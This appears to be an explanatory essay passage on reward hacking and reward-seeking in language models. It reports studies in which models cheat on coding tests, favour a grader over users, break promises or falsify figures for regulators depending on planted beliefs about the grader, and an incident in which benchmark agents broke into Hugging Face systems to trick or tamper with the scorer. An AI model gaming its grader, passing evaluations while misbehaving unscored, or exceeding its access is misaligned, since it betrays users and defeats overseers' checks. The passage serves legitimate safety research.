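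These results come from a single model and a single coding environment, and other language models did the grading. A team at the UK AI Security Institute tried a similar replication and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models it tested. The basic finding that cheating can spread to other behaviour has more support. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared reward-hacking versions of OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o with versions that didn't hack, using three datasets that test for deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour.

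Cheating can also spread to new settings where it still scores highly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models which learned to cheat in one coding testbed also cheated on problems from two others, HumanEval and LeetCode, though less often on the harder LeetCode problems. The cheating solutions passed the tests visible to the models. If the specified objective is to pass visible tests, these solutions score highly on the new problems too, so this is again a specification failure. The counterfactual test can therefore give at least two different results for "reward hacking that generalizes", depending on whether the reward in the new setting can also be hacked.

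### Models that pursue the reward itself

The test's verdicts are harder to interpret if the learned goal is to get a high score.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it keeps track of its grader (whatever process scores its outputs) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn plenty of reward without being reward-seeking, as the CoinRun agent did in training with no notion of what a reward is.

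They give a simple example from the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. A user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained a block of data showing that the grader rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user's request in order to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose this transcript for its clarity, so it isn't evidence of how often such things happen, although in their tests for this kind of behaviour two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training.)

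Suppose that grader had been the specified objective. An even number would score highly, so producing one would correctly count as a specification failure under the test. The designers might then fix the grader so that it rewarded what users ask for, run the model again and get an odd number. After this apparent fix, the model would still be following the grader, and could go wrong again wherever the next grader was faulty or missing.

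This is why a high score doesn't show that the model learned the intended goal. The score shows what the reward favours in that setting. It doesn't show whether the model's goal is the rewarded outcome or the reward itself, because both goals lead to the same high-scoring behaviour wherever a grader is present and the model can predict how it scores. Langosco and colleagues' fix for CoinRun, adding levels where the two goals diverge, doesn't help much here, since a model that can predict the grader's scoring will earn full marks in the new levels too. Without a grader, a reward-seeking model's goal doesn't determine what it will do, though it might keep behaving the same way out of habit.

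Højmark and colleagues see the same problem in safety evaluations, which are another kind of grader. A reward-seeking model could pass them all and still behave badly when it predicts that it won't be scored.

### Changing what the model believes about its grader

If the reward doesn't distinguish the two goals, an investigator may still be able to tell them apart by changing what the model believes about the reward. A model that wants to do what its users want should keep doing so even if it comes to believe that the grader prefers something else, while a reward-seeking model should switch to what it thinks the grader prefers. Opening the lid of the box similarly shows whether an agent has a wrong belief or a wrong goal, but it corrects a false belief, whereas here the investigator plants one.

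Telling the model in the prompt what the grader wants doesn't work well, because a capable model may suspect a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 learned from a prompt that its user and its grader preferred different styles of code. It treated this as a test and wrote the code the user preferred. Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, in which they trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that describe the grader's preferences as established fact. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it, so that the model can't just imitate behaviour it has read about.

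The first attempts changed a model's beliefs about one party at a time. They failed because the model's code changed by about the same amount whichever party the beliefs concerned. The model's written reasoning explains this result. When a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law required a certain style, it concluded that the leadership would want to obey the law. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's favourite style may only be assuming that users like it too.

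They therefore set two parties against each other. In one copy of the model, the documents state that the grader prefers style f and that another party, such as users, prefers the alternative. In the other copy, the preferences are reversed. If R is the share of responses that use f, the measure is

R(grader prefers f, users prefer the alternative) − R(grader prefers the alternative, users prefer f).

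The difference in rates is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows users. To compare behaviours with very different starting rates, researchers usually convert each rate r to log odds, ln(r / (1 − r)), before subtracting.

Højmark and colleagues began with choices that hardly matter, such as single or double quotation marks in computer code. To check the method, they trained three copies of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified the party each copy was trained to please. With the copy trained to please the grader, swapping the preferences of the grader and users changed how often it used one style by 81 percentage points. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader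 instead. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that copy's training, and note that the original model already leaned toward the grader. They may be right, but a method biased toward finding reward-seeking would give the same result, so the comparisons between models are more convincing than any single number.

The main comparison uses checkpoints of o3 from a capabilities training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earliest one. Results changed comparatively little for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership. This makes it less likely that the later checkpoints had just become better at absorbing documents of any kind.

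The researchers then repeated the test, this time for honesty instead of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its work only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
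| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each condition, the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The late checkpoint was therefore most honest when the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished by any means. The researchers found a similar pattern in a second task, where the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators.

If the real grader only checked whether the code passed its tests, either copy of the model would earn the same high score when it broke the promise, and counterfactual reward evaluation would correctly identify a specification failure. But it wouldn't show that one copy kept its promise 91 percent of the time because of what it believed about the grader, or that this copy could stop being honest if its belief changed.

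Learning to cheat also seems to make models more reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. The one based on gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The one based on Kimi K2.5 shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The documents didn't mention editing test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them. This might also partly explain why cheating in one environment can affect behaviour in others, although neither group of researchers tested this directly.

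These figures are less trustworthy if the documents don't really change what a model believes, and Jose and Stastny give some reason to doubt that they do. They also used synthetic documents, about 56,000 in total, to persuade Llama that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model expressed this view when asked and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never read the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55. Training had changed what the model would say about reward hacking without removing whatever association it had between cheating and bad behaviour.

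This casts only limited doubt on the o3 results. Jose and Stastny tried to override an association the model already had. When they used documents to create a new association, between reward hacking and a particular style of ethical reasoning, it carried over into later training. An invented preference for single quotation marks is likewise new to the model. Højmark and colleagues also measure models' behavior after exposure to the documents rather than their stated beliefs, and a shift from 87 to 9 percent is hard to explain if the documents changed only the model's stated beliefs.

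A small shift is much harder to interpret. It could mean that the model isn't reward-seeking, that it never learned what the documents said, or that it didn't recall them during the task. Højmark and colleagues found that recall was poor in some environments, and they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Their evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one training run, mostly on short tasks. They also worry that more capable models may detect planted beliefs. For now, a large shift toward the grader is good evidence of reward-seeking, but the absence of one doesn't rule it out.

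### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 may have involved the same motive. AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The Decoder relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, then investigated with Redwood Research and found that about 700 agents had taken part. According to METR (2026), agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, gives their most common reason as wanting to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. That sounds like reward-seeking,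 but the evidence is the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove them. Nobody can run the test from the published findings, because they don't include the reward that trained these models. The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. The benchmark's scorer might well have given cheats full marks, since the agents were mistaken in fearing that it would fail an obvious cheat. But it is a poor substitute for the training reward, because it scored an evaluation and needn't resemble what the models were trained on. OpenAI could run the test by applying the original reward to the transcripts and checking whether similar behaviour had earned reward in training. Until it publishes such results, the verdict is undetermined.
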